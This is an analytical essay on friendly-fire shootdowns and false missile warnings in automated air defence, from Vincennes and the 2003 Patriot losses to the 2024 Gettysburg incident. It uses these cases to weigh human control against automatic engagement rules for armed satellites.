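USS Sides was a frigate about 18 nautical miles from Vincennes. Its specialists correctly identified the airliner's commercial transponder signal, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's case study of Vincennes. Its captain, David Carlson, also noted that the aircraft was emitting no fighter radar and that an F-14 had little ability to attack ships. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he later wrote that Vincennes had a reputation for aggression and was nicknamed "Robo Cruiser".

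Carlson's judgement was sound, but his decision was easier because the airliner was not heading for his ship and nobody was shooting at him. A fairer comparison might be the month before, when US ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft and vessels 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft, apparently without shooting any down. The revised rules did not require captains to fire at everything that approached.

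Crowe argued that the crew's mistakes were not decisive. Without the F-14 report, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, a crew that made no mistakes would also have shot down the airliner. That would be a serious criticism of the rules and procedures, and it is hard to reconcile with the recommendation to leave those rules alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer.

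*Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Crowe as saying that the captain had never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. This shows how the burden of proof had shifted since the Stark incident, when the officer in charge waited for evidence that an aircraft had come to attack.

The revised wording probably explains little of this shift, since the old rules already allowed a captain to act on an imminent threat. The emphasis that came with it probably explains more, as does the memory of the 37 dead, since the inquiry lists the Stark attack among the captain's reasons for firing. The April extension may also have contributed by bringing American ships closer to Iranian gunboats. Even so, the permissive rule led to a shootdown only in combination with the gunfight and at least two false reports,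 both of which the crew of Sides avoided.

A rule about missiles would have separated the two cases much better than a rule about intent. The airliner was flying at about 197 metres per second and more than 4,000 metres up, whereas an Exocet flies at around 300 metres per second just above the waves. A trigger that required high speed at very low height would have applied to the Exocet but not to the airliner. However, such a rule lets a hostile aircraft shoot first, and the ship then has about a minute and a half to destroy the missile once it comes over the horizon.

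### Patriot, 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had a rule for engaging missiles, but its software misclassified aircraft as missiles.

A British board of inquiry reported the following year that Patriot's software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software classified tracks by measurements such as speed and flight path, and it calculated that the Tornado was heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They complied with the rules, which allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence.

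The board found that the classification criteria were far too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq might use. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably stopped working, and the battery lacked some of the codes it needed to interrogate aircraft. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so it had little contact with anyone who could see the wider air picture. Training had taught the crew to recognise generic threats but not false alarms.

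The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. Waiting could have killed the crew if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile. They had no way to tell which it was, and the software did not show how close the track was to the limits of its category.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that crews had kept their launchers on standby since the Tornado's loss to prevent another automatic shot. When the false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". This removed the only barrier to a launch, because the system was still set to engage automatically, and it fired without an order to fire. A permission for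 a satellite needs to keep "prepare to burn" separate from "burn", so that an order to prepare cannot start a burn.

Between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to him, destroying the radar but hurting nobody. He was defending himself because the Patriot had misclassified his aircraft, and his own warning equipment was working as intended.

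The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a short summary of its review in January 2005. The board found three main problems: identification equipment that performed poorly, weak links between Patriot and the rest of the air defence network, and a largely automatic operating method in which operators were trained to trust the software. That method suited a heavy missile attack, which did not occur. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training to support this. It also recommended better identification and a shared air picture.

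The review reports that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with at least eight successes, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. Even at that low rate, friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of the eleven objects the batteries engaged, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. For only one engagement in a hundred to be a mistake under those conditions, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one friendly shootdown per 450,000 sorties.

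An armed satellite would have the same problem, because harmless launches and close approaches far outnumber attacks. Even with a very accurate classifier, most of the objects the satellite hit could be harmless.

### The Phalanx on automatic

On 25 February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun, the same type that had not fired on Stark, in automatic mode. Iraq had fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of American and British ships off Kuwait. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that attracts a missile's radar. Jarrett's gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit Missouri, two or three miles away.

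The public account comes from a later Defense Department review of exposure to depleted uranium, which the gun's ammunition contained. It attributes the incident to the automatic mode and reports no injuries. It omits the settings the crew had chosen and whether anyone had time to intervene. A burst lasts only a few seconds, so someone would have needed a hand already on the switch to veto it.

Both ships were following sensible rules. Missouri's decoys applied no force, and Jarrett's gun was set to detect the kind of radar echo that decoys are designed to produce. The danger came from using the two together. A satellite that releases decoys near an armed one could create a similar danger. A limit that stopped the gun from firing in Missouri's direction would have prevented the hits, but it would also have stopped the gun from firing at a missile coming from that side.

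One of the Silkworms fell into the sea. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the other with a missile, after an officer correctly judged that a radar contact was a Silkworm and not an American aircraft returning from a raid, although the two looked very similar on his screen. Psychologists have taken some interest in his decision. If the contact had been an American aircraft, the crew would have faced an inquiry for shooting it down on the same evidence.

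The same type of gun intercepted a cruise missile in the Red Sea on 30 January 2024. US officials told CNN that the missile, fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. The five-second pause that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed would leave about one second, which is too short for any crew to use.

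The Gravely incident is good evidence that a last automatic layer can save a ship. The Navy has not publicly explained why the longer-range defences did not stop the missile earlier. They may have missed, or the crew may have seen the missile too late or hesitated to fire. Each explanation would require a different change to the rules, and a published inquiry could have established which was right.

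### Launches that were not attacks

Early-warning centres have reported missile attacks that did not exist and have misread a real launch, even though a launch may seem like the most obvious trigger for a defensive response.

| Date | What the warning indicated | Actual cause | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | An exercise scenario had entered the live US warning system | Checks with satellites and radars found no missiles |
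| June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty chip in US communications equipment | The displays were inconsistent, and the sensors showed nothing |
| September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflected off clouds into a Soviet satellite's sensor | An officer doubted so small an attack, and ground radar confirmed nothing |
| January 1995 | A possible missile from a submarine near Norway | A scientific rocket studying the northern lights | Its path led away from Russia |

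The 1979 and 1980 warnings came from faults in the systems downstream of the sensors. A rule based only on the final display would have accepted both warnings, however many conditions it contained, because the exercise scenario described an entire attack in convincing detail. Requiring two sensors is useful only if the computer receives their data separately. In the 1983 case, a requirement for radar confirmation would have worked well. The Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm before he could be sure, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. That inference was reasonable for a nuclear war but would be useless for a satellite, which a single missile can destroy.

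The Norwegian rocket was real, and Norway had notified Russia weeks in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews, and the warning reached President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. An exemption for announced launches would have failed here because the computer would have treated the launch as unannounced. It would have failed in the opposite way in the 2021 Russian test, by exempting a launch that was announced but used to attack a satellite.

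The rocket climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres, passing through the altitudes where most low-orbit satellites fly. An evasive manoeuvre by a satellite directly in its path would have been justified, whatever the scientists intended.

False warnings were also more common than the famous cases suggest. A 1980 report by Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart counted 147 in eighteen months that were serious enough for US officers to assess whether an attack was under way, or one every three or four days. If the satellite in the earlier example, with enough fuel for five dodges, had moved each time, it would have run out in less than three weeks. It makes sense to start tracking when a launch is detected, but detection is a poor reason to do anything that the satellite cannot undo.

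### Friendly fire since 2024

The best-documented recent case happened in December 2024, and the US Navy published its findings a year later. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the fighters for anti-ship cruise missiles, after Houthi missiles and drones had threatened the carrier group earlier that night.

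Like the captain of Vincennes, Gettysburg's captain made the decision to fire himself. The inquiry found that he had a poor understanding of the situation and that his team did too little to correct it. It also criticised the ship's limited training with the rest of the carrier group and described problems with identification equipment. It judged that decision neither reasonable nor prudent.

In 1988, investigators called the Vincennes captain's decision prudent, given what his crew had told him. The Gettysburg inquiry instead considered all the information available on the ship. The difference matters for an automatic rule because a satellite that moves in response to a false track has acted correctly on its inputs. Investigators who looked only at those inputs would find nothing to fix. They also need to examine what other sensors showed at the time and why the satellite did not receive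 that data.

In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters came down over Kuwait. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members had survived. Some press reports later suggested that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot was responsible, rather than a missile battery. No findings have been published on the weapon, its mode or the rules in force, so the incident is weak evidence for or against automation. It does show that allies still misidentify each other's aircraft during Iranian missile and drone attacks. The shorter war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 seems to have led to no public inquiry into such failures.

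### Have air defences eroded human control?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that decades of automation in air defence have made human control increasingly meaningless. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and studied the downing of Iran Air 655, the Patriot shootdowns, and the losses of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Iran in 2020. They say operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, leaving them with a few tasks that are "minimal but impossibly complex". They also argue that governments have come to accept this reduced role as normal without openly deciding to.

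They set three conditions for meaningful control. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's decision instead of simply trusting it.

The Tornado's loss fits this argument closely. The battery's crew did not know that the anti-radiation category was too broad, had little outside information, and had only a minute to question the classification. The F/A-18 case fits even better, if Scharre's account is right, because the machine fired before anyone had decided to fire.

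The Vincennes shootdown is a poor example of a machine displacing human judgement, because the computer had the right height and transponder code and people supplied the wrong ones. Work argues that the commanders were overloaded and that better automation to combine the data might have prevented the shootdown. He adds that weapons with autonomous functions have proved effective and reliable in combat over eight decades. Bode and Watts could fairly reply that the captain met none of their three conditions either. But more time and a better display would have helped him, and automation would have provided some of that help.

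An Iranian missile unit shot down Flight 752 as it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the unit had moved without correctly realigning its radar, so the airliner appeared to be approaching from a different direction. The authority said the operator could not reach his command centre and fired without permission, although his orders required him to hold fire in that situation. This account comes from the government responsible, and Canadian investigators criticised it for leaving much unexplained. If the account is accurate, the rule for a lost link was sound but nothing in the equipment enforced it. A satellite's software could enforce such a rule, though the satellite would still need protection against a misaligned sensor.

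Four kinds of failure cannot show how often human control fails across 28 systems, because nobody investigates a shot that a supervisor prevented. Suppose a defence computer wrongly recommends firing 100 times, and supervisors stop 90 of the shots. The other ten bring down aircraft, and all ten inquiries find a supervisor who trusted the machine. If the supervisors had stopped only ten shots, 90 inquiries would have found the same thing. The experiments on automation bias avoid this problem because researchers count every decision, but the volunteers are in no danger.

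Near misses also often go unrecorded. In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen mistakenly fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea. Both missed because of technical faults. If they had hit the drone, there would have been wreckage and probably a much fuller public account of the same human decision.

Accounts of successful defences have a different bias, because navies announce the missiles they shoot down but seldom publish the settings, the time available or the number of false tracks the crew rejected. Ships in the Red Sea fired hundreds of missiles and shells at Houthi weapons after October 2023, and many crews survived attacks that a slower response might not have stopped. These cases are evidence against the claim that automatic defence usually fails, but they cannot show that human control was meaningful. When every target is hostile, a crew that approves every recommendation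 looks as successful as one that checks them.

A better record would include every alert, the crew's decision and, where it was later established, the object's true identity. SpaceX's reports on Starlink come closer to this than any public military record, since they give both the total number of manoeuvres and the failures. The Patriot review came close for one month of war. For most other systems, careful decisions become public only by chance. The Naval Institute's analysis describes how Coontz handled an Iraqi fighter because another one hit Stark three days later.
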